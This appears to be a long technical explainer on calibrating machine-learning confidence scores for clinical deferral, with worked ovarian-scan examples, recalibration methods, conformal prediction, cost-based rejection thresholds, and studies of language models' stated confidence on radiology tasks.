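# Calibrated confidence in human-in-the-loop decisions: deferral, active learning, unfamiliar inputs and clinical utility

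## What a confidence score can and cannot tell a decision-maker

Many machine-learning models return an answer for each case along with a confidence score, which is a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a woman has an ultrasound scan of an ovarian tumour and a model returns "benign, 90%". A hospital can use such scores in four ways. It can use the score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or have a specialist read the scan (deferral). It can compare scores across an archive of unlabelled scans to choose which ones specialists should label next for the model to learn from (active learning). It can treat an odd score as a warning that the scan is unlike the training data, perhaps because it comes from a different machine. Or it can show the score to the doctor, who decides how much weight to give the model's answer.

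### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when stated confidence agrees with observed frequency: of the answers that carry 90% confidence, 90% are right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the formal version. If ŷ(X) is the model's answer for case X, s(X) its score and Y the truth, the model is perfectly calibrated when

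P(Y = ŷ(X) | s(X) = t) = t, for every t between 0 and 1.

A single scan can neither confirm nor refute the 90%. Only a long run of scans with the same score can do that.

A confidence score discriminates well if it tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

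Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties, as two imaginary models show. Each reads 1,000 scans and gets 700 right. Model A attaches 70% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B attaches 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Suppose a specialist has time to read 300 of the scans. Model A's scores are all the same, so the hospital can only pick scans at random, and 300 random scans will contain about 90 of the 300 errors. With Model B, the hospital can send the specialist every scan scored below 97%, which will include all 300 errors. But Model B's scores are very poor as probabilities, and a doctor who trusted the answers marked 95% would be wrong every time.

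Model B is also much easier to repair, because changing its 99% scores to 100% and its 95% scores to 0% makes it calibrated as well. Relabelling doesn't help Model A, because it gives every scan a score of 70%, and any new score would also be the same for every scan. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 60%. Rabanser and Papernot give the general rule that a recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same cases at the top of the list, so the accuracy on those cases does not change.

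Calibration also comes in degrees. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a grouping of cases. A model is calibrated for a grouping if the probability it gives each case equals the average frequency in that case's group. At one extreme, all patients form a single group and everyone gets the overall rate, much as in Model A. At the other, the groups are as fine as the model's inputs allow, and the model's probabilities are the true ones. Saying that a model is calibrated therefore means little unless we know how fine the grouping was.

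Real models fall between A and B, and some measurements come close to the textbook contrast. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Only 53% were correct, but the model's probabilities averaged 97%. Recalibration lowered that average to 53%, closely matching the accuracy, but the score remained poor at picking out the errors, with an AUROC of 0.64 before recalibration and 0.62 after.

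*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows the reverse case. It compares two confidence scores from one forecasting model: the probability the model wrote out, and the estimate of a probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. Their AUROCs were practically equal, at 0.756 and 0.758. But forecasts with a written confidence of 93% came true only 70% of the time, while the probe's estimates stayed close to the observed frequencies. A hospital sorting cases by confidence could use either score, but a doctor reading the number as a probability would be much better off with the probe.

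When a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones poorly, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues found published AUROCs of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions, with a best figure of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical ones. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers to cut the error rate to 5% also removed 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. In a clinic, a person would have to read those withheld cases even though the model had them right.

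### Confidence in an answer and the probability of disease

If a model has only two possible answers, "benign, 90%" also means a 10% probability of cancer, and treatment often depends on that second number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend 10% as the threshold for advanced rather than conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. A woman whose result is "benign, 90%" is exactly at that threshold, so she would get advanced surgery even though the model's most likely answer is benign. Clinicians from different countries put the threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, so the same score could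 lead to either operation.

In medical papers, "discrimination" usually means how well the predicted probability separates patients who have the disease from patients who do not. It can also mean how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For the first kind, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. That figure does not measure the second kind, and it does not measure calibration either. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for surgery.

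Confidence can be calibrated across all of a model's answers or separately for each class it predicts. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) imagine a model that diagnoses two equally common types of patient. It predicts disease 1 for the first type with 60% confidence and is right for 20% of them. It predicts disease 2 for the second type, also with 60% confidence, and is right for all of them. Overall, 60% of the answers are right, so the confidence is calibrated, but it is 40 percentage points too high for the first type and 40 points too low for the second. Gupta and Ramdas found a similar pattern in a real image classifier. Among its answers with 50% to 60% confidence, overall accuracy matched average confidence, but accuracy was about 20% when the model predicted one particular class and about 90% when it predicted another.

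Their remedy is to check the score separately for each answer the model gives. Medical studies more often check the predicted probability of one disease across all patients, including those for whom the model gave a different answer. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls this second check class-wise calibration and shows the difference with small examples. Suppose one patient has probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for three diseases, and another has 40%, 60% and 0%. A check of the 40% predictions for the first disease includes both patients, but a check of answers given with 40% confidence includes only the first, because the model's answer for the second patient is the second disease, at 60%. Some clinical papers, including *A multidimensional ODE-based model of Alzheimer's disease progression*, report both checks.

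### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A score of 60% can have different causes. The scan may be blurred, or benign and malignant tumours may look alike on ultrasound, so that even perfect knowledge of how scans relate to diagnoses would not settle the answer. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the training data may have included too few tumours of this type, which causes epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, distinguishes them by the effect of more data. More training cases of the same sort should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Another measurement from the patient, such as the level of a protein in the blood, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

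According to *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, aleatoric uncertainty helps clinicians recognise ambiguous cases that need further evaluation, while epistemic uncertainty signals that the model should abstain. The distinction also matters for labelling, because the model will learn very little from a specialist's opinion on a scan that is too blurred to read.

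For an individual patient, epistemic uncertainty can be very large without showing up in the usual performance figures. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models of ovarian-cancer risk at each of three training-set sizes. The models differed in the random sample of patients, the statistical method, the definition of measurements such as tumour size, and the hospital that supplied the data. Each then estimated the risk of the same 100 women. The models performed well overall, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But with 10,000 synthetic training patients per model, the central 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points in the worst case. On average, about 11% of the models placed a woman on the opposite side of the 10% surgical threshold from the majority.

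Larger samples fixed only part of this. When only the random sample of patients varied, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 cut the average span from 22 points to 4, but the spread due to modelling choices and differences between hospitals barely changed. "Lack of data" is therefore an imprecise description of epistemic uncertainty. The proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the uncertainty is not noise and no amount of data from the setting of use removes it, but a single observation obtained in another way does.

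### Where scores come from

An image classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer, and the simplest confidence score is the largest of these. Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities, which lowers the score where the networks disagree. Averaging can reorder the cases by confidence, which is its advantage over rescaling the output of one network. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of everyday images, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common rescaling method, improved calibration but left the shortfall from an ideal ranking largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced that shortfall the most.

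Researchers also use ensembles to separate two kinds of uncertainty. They use the average spread of each network's probabilities to measure data uncertainty (ambiguity in the data), and the disagreement between networks to measure model uncertainty (lack of knowledge). These measures do not separate the two kinds cleanly. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews results in which measures of data uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures of model uncertainty did. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that common methods overestimate data uncertainty and underestimate model uncertainty. A low estimate of model uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned enough.

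Developers can get a confidence score from a language model by using the probabilities of the words in its answer, by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by prompting the model for a score. Prompting for a score takes little compute and works without access to the model's internals, but the scores are often uninformative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the scores clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

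Stated confidence shows the same bunching on medical questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation answered 2,487 examination questions and stated over 80% confidence whether or not they were right. The probabilities they assigned to the words in their answers were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for correct answers. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence but took more computation. It found no prompt style that helped consistently.

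Stated confidence is sometimes as useful as raw probabilities. In the GPT-4.1 data above, the beliefs that researchers elicited from the model averaged 55%, close to its actual accuracy, and ranked its decisions about as well as its raw probabilities did. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two models beat a human tester on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration, several did worse than a calibrated random guesser, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A hospital therefore has to measure the quality of a model's confidence, because it cannot infer this from the quality of the model's answers.

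### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate such as 90%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, show one for a slide of colon tissue: "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma". A longer list indicates a less certain model. The standard way to build such sets is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts. In its most common form, developers take a finished model and some labelled cases that it did not train on. They measure how badly the model's probabilities fit the true answer in each case, and find the level of misfit that about 90% of the cases stay within. For a new patient, the set contains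 every answer within that level. The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set and α is the tolerated error rate, in this case 10%. Statisticians call the rate at which sets contain the truth their coverage. It has nothing to do with coverage in deferral, which is the share of cases the model decides without a person.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets of possible answers are larger. It requires that new cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both came from the same source in random order. The guarantee is also an average across cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports an experiment on seven skin conditions in which the sets met the target overall but contained the true answer too rarely for melanoma and too often for harmless moles. The guarantee also averages over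 possible calibration samples. Kladny and colleagues found that with only 10 calibration cases, 19% of samples produced sets that contained the truth less than 85% of the time, against a target of 90%; with 200 cases, that shortfall disappeared. When the only possible answers are benign and malignant, a set can do little more than name one or list both, and listing both does not help a surgeon.

### What each use asks of the score

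Even for deferral alone, the requirements on a confidence score depend on the rule. If a hospital sends a fixed share of scans to specialists, only the order of the scores matters. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that accuracy on the accepted cases stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Model B would serve such a hospital perfectly. If the rule is to defer every case scored below 90%, Model B sends nothing to the specialist and all 300 errors go through. A third rule gives each case to whoever is more likely to be right, so it must be possible to compare the model's chance of being right with the doctor's. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each of them is better.

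Even a score with good discrimination and calibration may not improve care. Van Calster and colleagues warn against concluding from these two properties that a model can aid decisions about surgery, because neither accounts for the harm that each kind of error does. Which of the four uses need a calibrated score, and which need only a good ranking?

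## Checking and correcting the score before relying on it

Before a hospital bases a rule on a model's confidence scores, it has to check their calibration on its own patients. The developer's figures usually come from sites with different scanners and referral patterns, and often a different share of patients with the disease. Any of these differences can change how often an answer given with 90% confidence is right.

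### Checking the score on local cases

The hospital first sets aside a sample of its own cases for which it knows the truth, say 1,000 ovarian scans with a diagnosis from surgery or follow-up. The developers must not have used these patients to train the model. Consecutive patients are best, because a sample picked for its difficulty would make the model look worse than it is in routine use. Staff then run the model, sort its answers into groups by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. Suppose they get this:

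| Stated confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 200 | 60% | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 70–89% | 300 | 80% | 75% | 5 points too high |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points too high |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) explains that overconfidence lets errors through with too little scrutiny, while underconfidence sends people cases that the model could have handled. The model in the table is overconfident at one end of its range and underconfident at the other.

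The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, ignoring its direction, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share right in group m − average confidence in group m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in group m and n is the total. For the table this is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points.

The Brier score needs no groups. For each case it takes the confidence as a fraction, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. If every case in the table has its group's average confidence, the Brier score is 0.170. It splits into three parts:

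0.170 = 0.008 (miscalibration) − 0.004 (separation) + 0.166 (overall error rate).

The first part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy of 79%, so it rewards a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. The third depends only on the overall accuracy. If a model gave the same answers but attached 79% confidence to every one, the first two parts would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.166. That is slightly better than the Brier score of the model in the table, even though a constant confidence score, like Model A's, cannot pick out errors. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a single value does not show which is lacking.

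### What an average can hide

The ECE depends on how the analyst groups the cases. If the hospital put all 1,000 scans in one group, average confidence would be 83.5% and accuracy 79%, so the ECE would fall from 8.5 points to 4.5 with no change in the model. The underconfident answers would cancel some of the overconfident ones. Very small groups can inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to 25 cases, chance alone will put the observed accuracy about 6 points away from 80% on average. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of groups and the number of cases in each.

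An average also gives little weight to cases near a decision threshold, because there are usually few of them. Suppose that 40 of the hospital's 1,000 women have a predicted probability of cancer close to the 10% threshold for advanced ovarian surgery, and that 8 of the 40 have cancer. The model's probability is then half of what it should be at the point where the surgeon has to decide, but these women add only 0.4 points to the ECE. Forty cases are also too few to be sure the model is wrong, since 8 or more cancers would turn up about 4% of the time even if the true rate were 10%. A hospital that cares about one threshold needs to collect extra cases around it.

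Errors in two groups of patients can cancel, as they did for the two predicted diseases in Gupta and Ramdas's example. If answers with 80% confidence are right for 90% of women before menopause and 70% of an equal number after it, the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Repeating the check separately for each group of patients that might differ can reveal these errors, but it leaves fewer cases per point.

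### Rare conditions

This kind of breakdown matters most when some conditions are rare. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict which of 25 conditions a patient in intensive care has. The researchers trained one model on health records, another on chest X-rays and several on both. They let each model withhold its most uncertain predictions, as if passing them to a doctor, and measured how well the remaining predictions separated patients with a condition from those without it.

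Withholding uncertain predictions from MedFuse, the main model that combined records and X-rays, made the remaining predictions worse on average, when it should have made them better. The AUROC for disease was 0.739 with no predictions withheld and 0.705 when averaged over all levels of withholding. The remaining predictions improved steadily for three conditions, but for four others the AUROC stayed close to chance.

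Lechuga López and colleagues blame failures of abstention on miscalibration that the usual average hides. MedFuse's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.08 points across all patients, but 49.20 among patients who had the condition being predicted and 8.86 among those who did not. In all three designs that combined records and X-rays, conditions with a larger error among the patients who had them tended to do worse when the model withheld predictions. They conclude that the models are overconfident about rare conditions, so abstention can fail where a doctor's review matters most.

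The 49-point figure needs careful interpretation because the formula groups patients by their true diagnosis, and a calibrated model can do badly on that measure. Suppose 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 6%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its error is 94 points among patients who have the condition, where the true frequency is 100%, and 6 points among the others. MedFuse's results for one group of upper respiratory diseases are similar, with errors of 92 and 6 points and an overall ECE of 0.68. For rare conditions, the large errors may mostly show that the model cannot recognise who is ill.

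That is still dangerous for a hospital that defers by confidence. A 6% probability of a rare condition is also 94% confidence that it is absent, so the rule accepts "absent". The rule defers patients with a probability nearer 50%, who are the ones with visible signs of the condition. The model gives the remaining sick patients a low probability, so the rule accepts a confident wrong answer for them. Part of the fall in AUROC occurs because the rule removes the sick patients who were easiest to recognise and sends them to a doctor. The experiment used old records from one benchmark and involved no doctors, so it does not show how many diagnoses a hospital would miss. A hospital can find out by counting, for each condition, the patients who had the disease but whose "absent" the rule would have accepted.

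### Temperature scaling

If the check turns up a consistent error, the hospital can often correct the scores without retraining the model. The most common method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017 after finding that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident. Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw number z_k for each possible answer k. Temperature scaling divides all of these numbers by a single constant T, the temperature:

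p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. The model's answer doesn't change, because the most probable answer stays the most probable. To choose the temperature, the developer tries different values on held-out cases and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer.

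With two possible answers, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. It converts the confidence to odds, raises the odds to the power 1/T, and converts the result back to a confidence. For the scans in the table, the best temperature T is about 1.56. A confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and 19 to the power 1/1.56 is about 6.6, or a confidence of 87%. The same calculation turns 80% into 71% and 60% into 56%.

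This reduces the ECE from 8.5 points to about 5. The top group's scores are now 2 points too high instead of 10, but the lowest group, which was already underconfident, is now 14 points too low instead of 10. One constant cannot raise some scores and lower others when all of them are above 50%, so temperature scaling works best when the model is overconfident throughout.

### Isotonic regression

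Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with an observed frequency, provided that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose five cases have confidences of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and the model is wrong, right, wrong, right and right.

1. Write 0 for each wrong answer and 1 for each right one, in order of confidence: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Look for a place where the sequence falls. Here it falls from the second case to the third.
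3. Replace those two values with their average: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Repeat until the sequence no longer falls anywhere. In this example one step is enough.

The hospital would then read 65% and 75% as 50%, and 85% as 100%. The example is tiny, but it shows why isotonic regression needs a lot of data. With few cases, the correction reflects chance variation in those cases. Applied to the three groups in the table, it would replace 60%, 80% and 95% with 70%, 75% and 85%, and the ECE would drop to zero. This wouldn't show that the corrected scores are calibrated for new cases, because the ECE would be measured on the same cases used to fit the correction. The hospital has to check the corrected scores on a separate set of cases.

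The same scans show that temperature scaling is more stable than isotonic regression but less flexible. Suppose the hospital had only 200 of them, with 40 in the lowest group. The observed accuracy of 70% in that group would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, and isotonic regression would pass all of this noise on to the corrected score. Temperature scaling uses all 200 cases to estimate one number, so its corrected score for the group would vary only between about 55% and 58%, but it would remain too low however many cases the hospital collected. A common rule of thumb is that temperature scaling needs a few hundred cases and isotonic regression about 1,000 or more. Both need more if errors are rare, because a few dozen errors are too few to estimate how accuracy varies with confidence across the whole range.

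### What recalibration cannot repair

Neither method adds information about which answers are wrong. In the example, isotonic regression removes the miscalibration part of the Brier score, lowering the total from 0.170 to 0.162. Most of the remainder arises because every group contains both right and wrong answers. The top group alone contains 75 of the 210 errors, and giving the whole group a new confidence score does not identify them. Isotonic regression can also lose a little of the ranking, because it gives the same confidence score to the cases it pools.

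In intensive care, Lechuga López and colleagues found that temperature scaling left MedFuse's average AUROC under withholding unchanged at 0.705. Giving extra weight to patients with rare conditions during training raised the average to 0.764, although the gains differed between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. The overall ECE also rose, from 2.08 points to 4.88, so a hospital choosing between these versions by ECE would have picked the one that was worse at deciding what to withhold.

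Recalibration based only on the score also cannot correct opposite errors in two groups of patients. If the model gives 80% to women both before and after menopause, any such correction moves both groups to the same new value. The hospital can fit a separate correction for each group if it has enough cases in both. A correction fitted on one population can fail on another, so the check is worth repeating when the patients or the equipment change.

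### Language models that read medical images

Language models make the check harder because the easiest probability to obtain is often the wrong one. When such a model writes "pleural effusion", it assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. Tang and Chen point out that this is not directly the probability that the patient has a pleural effusion. Their model, OmniMed-Jev, takes a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each. They compared it with a version that used the same underlying model and training images but wrote its answers as text.

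The tests covered naming a tissue or organ, listing the findings on a chest X-ray, counting blood cells and estimating measurements such as how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Accuracy was similar, but the gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies was 9 to 126 times smaller in every task except counting. This suggests that medical language models are poorly calibrated partly because of the way they give their answers. However, OmniMed-Jev also had an extra trained component and learned from more labels per image, which may also explain the improvement. The tests were also small, with at most 200 cases per task.

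Most chatbot users see only the confidence the chatbot expresses in words. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, say that current models are often overconfident in these statements. They train a model to express calibrated confidence in the reports it writes, so that radiologists know which parts to verify.

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, now scores confidence along with accuracy. The first version, in 2025, had 50 difficult cases and counted only correct diagnoses. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

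The lab has tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on the 200 cases in RadLE 2.0. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the design. Each model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

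The gap was much smaller on accuracy alone. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists, but it did not rank first when the scoring included confidence. A third model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, was best at recognising which cases to hand to a person. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

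The scoring rule is fairly lenient towards guessing. If a confident error loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, a confident answer gains points on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A hospital would require a much higher chance of being right for a diagnosis that no radiologist reviews. The points also combine diagnostic skill with self-knowledge, so the score of 758 is not a measure of calibration. The lab has announced a full scientific paper but has not yet published it.

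### Stated confidence on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence more directly, using brain MRI. Eight open-weight models classified 3,888 single slices by whether they showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. Of these slices, 1,206 came from people treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of those slices showed annotated tumour or treatment-related change. The other 2,682 came from healthy volunteers.

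For each model, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold to find the one that accepted the most slices while keeping the error rate among them below a target. They chose the thresholds using the known outcomes, which favors the models. Even so, no threshold for any model met a 5% error target on the glioma patients. At 10%, Google's Gemma-4-12B could accept 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could accept more than 2.5%. At 20%, the best result was 57.8%, from Qwen3.6-27B. Temperature scaling would not change these numbers, because it leaves the slices in the same order of confidence.

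The models' confidence depended mainly on which answer they gave. Across both populations, Gemma-4-12B had an average confidence of 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumour and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. For "no tumour" the average was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula for the covariance between confidence c and correctness z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

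Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q Cov(c, z | "yes") + (1 − q) Cov(c, z | "no").

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidences of "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The first term comes from the model being more confident in one answer than in the other. Only the last two terms reflect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among cases given the same answer.

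The first term can change sign from one patient population to another. Among the glioma patients, Gemma-4-12B's "yes" was right 83% of the time and its "no" about 44%, so "yes", the answer it gave more confidently, was also more reliable. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, and the correlation between the model's confidence and its correctness was −0.82. The correlation had opposite signs in the two populations for all eight models, though for some it was close to zero. To rule out scanner differences as the cause, the researchers reweighted the glioma slices so that only 10% showed a lesion. The share of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%.

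Accepting every "yes" answer, regardless of confidence, sometimes covered more cases than using a confidence threshold. With a 20% error target, this rule covered 51.9% of the glioma slices for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 48.3% for the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B, a version of an earlier Gemma model trained for medicine, the rule covered 35.2% and the best threshold covered none. Qwen3.6-27B was a partial exception, because its "yes" answers as a whole narrowly missed the target and a confidence threshold removed enough of the errors to meet it.

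Confidence also didn't help identify the cases the models were most likely to miss. The models found between 3% and 46% of the smallest lesions, depending on the model, and many more of the large ones, but their average confidence hardly changed. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice the share of the largest lesions as of the smallest, while its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

Testing on the wrong population could also make a poor model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% error target on healthy volunteers without deferring any slices, because it rarely reported a tumour, but it missed more than half of the lesions in the glioma patients.

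The labels are the weakest part of the study. They come from outlines that annotators drew using several types of MRI image, whereas each model received one slice of one type, and no radiologist read the slices under the same conditions. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable. The researchers repeated the test for four models on slices with large lesions and on slices far from any outline, where the labels should be more reliable, and still found no threshold that met the 5% target. The study covered only open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for the larger commercial models in RadLE 2.0. It also tested only the confidence that models state. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a comparison across five models and three sets of medical image questions in which probabilities taken from the model's output, and probes of its internal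 activations, often allowed safer automation than stated confidence did.

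## Setting the threshold at which a case goes to a person

The brain-scan test used error targets of 5%, 10% and 20%. A hospital can work out its own target if it can estimate how much harm a wrong answer does, how often its specialists are wrong, and what a specialist's reading costs.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The calculation comes from early work on automatic pattern recognition. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases and how errors trade off against rejections. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, a classifier should answer only if its highest probability is above 1 minus the penalty for a rejection, where the penalty for an error is 1.

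When a rejected case goes to a specialist, the cost of rejection has two parts, because specialists take time and also make mistakes. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, c the cost of a reading and h the specialist's error rate. If the model's chance of being right is p, then on average

- letting the model decide costs (1 − p)L
- sending the case to the specialist costs c + hL.

The model should decide only if (1 − p)L is smaller than c + hL, which means

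p > 1 − h − c/L.

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 units, a specialist's reading counts as a loss of 2, and specialists get 8% of scans wrong. Deferring a scan then has an expected loss of 2 + 8 = 10 units, and the threshold for the model's chance of being right is 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.90. If the model has a 94% chance of being right about a scan, letting it decide has an expected loss of 6 units, so the scan should stay with the model. At 80% the expected loss would be 20 units, so a specialist should read the scan.

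In this example the specialist's error rate matters more than the price of a reading. Doubling the price lowers the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.88, but doubling the error rate lowers it to 0.82. A hospital that assumes its specialists are always right would set the threshold at 0.98 and send them many scans that the model reads more accurately. The formula assumes that specialists are equally accurate on every scan. If their accuracy varies by case and readings are free, the best rule, derived by Nalisnick and colleagues, gives each case to the model or the specialist, whichever is more likely to be right.

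### What an overconfident score costs

The p in the formula is the true chance of being right, so a hospital can apply the rule to the model's score only if the score is calibrated. Suppose the model gives 95% confidence to a group of scans but is right on only 85% of them. The score is above the 0.90 threshold, so the scans stay with the model at an average cost of 15 units each, whereas the specialist would have cost 10. Over 1,000 such scans, the hospital spends 5,000 units more than if the specialist had read them.

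Underconfidence is just as costly as overconfidence when it puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model is right 95% of the time but reports 85%, its scans go to the specialist and the hospital pays 10 units for each, when accepting the model's answer would have cost 5 on average. A model that reports 99% when it is right 93% of the time adds no cost, because both numbers are above 0.90 and lead to the same decision. Miscalibration adds cost only when it moves cases across the threshold, and the expected calibration error does not measure how much of it does.

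The top group in the hospital's local check had this problem, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%. Temperature scaling lowered its confidence to 87%, which is below the 0.90 threshold, so those scans now go to the specialist. No other group is above the threshold either, so with these costs the corrected model sends every scan to the specialist. This is the right result because the model's answers are never accurate enough to cost less than a reading, although the uncorrected scores made the top group's answers look as if they were.

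### When one kind of error is worse than the other

Missing a cancer usually does more harm than operating on a benign tumour. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general version of Chow's rule, which works for any set of losses. Under this rule, the classifier gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, unless that loss is greater than the loss from rejecting the case, in which case it rejects.

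The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery implies that a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as needless advanced surgery, the same kind of weighting that net benefit uses. Suppose these two errors carry losses of 90 and 10 units, and a specialist's reading carries a loss of 4, including the specialist's own errors. If the probability of cancer is q, the average loss is 90q for answering "benign" and 10(1 − q) for answering "malignant". Both exceed 4 when q is between 4.4% and 60%, so the specialist should read the scans of women in that range.

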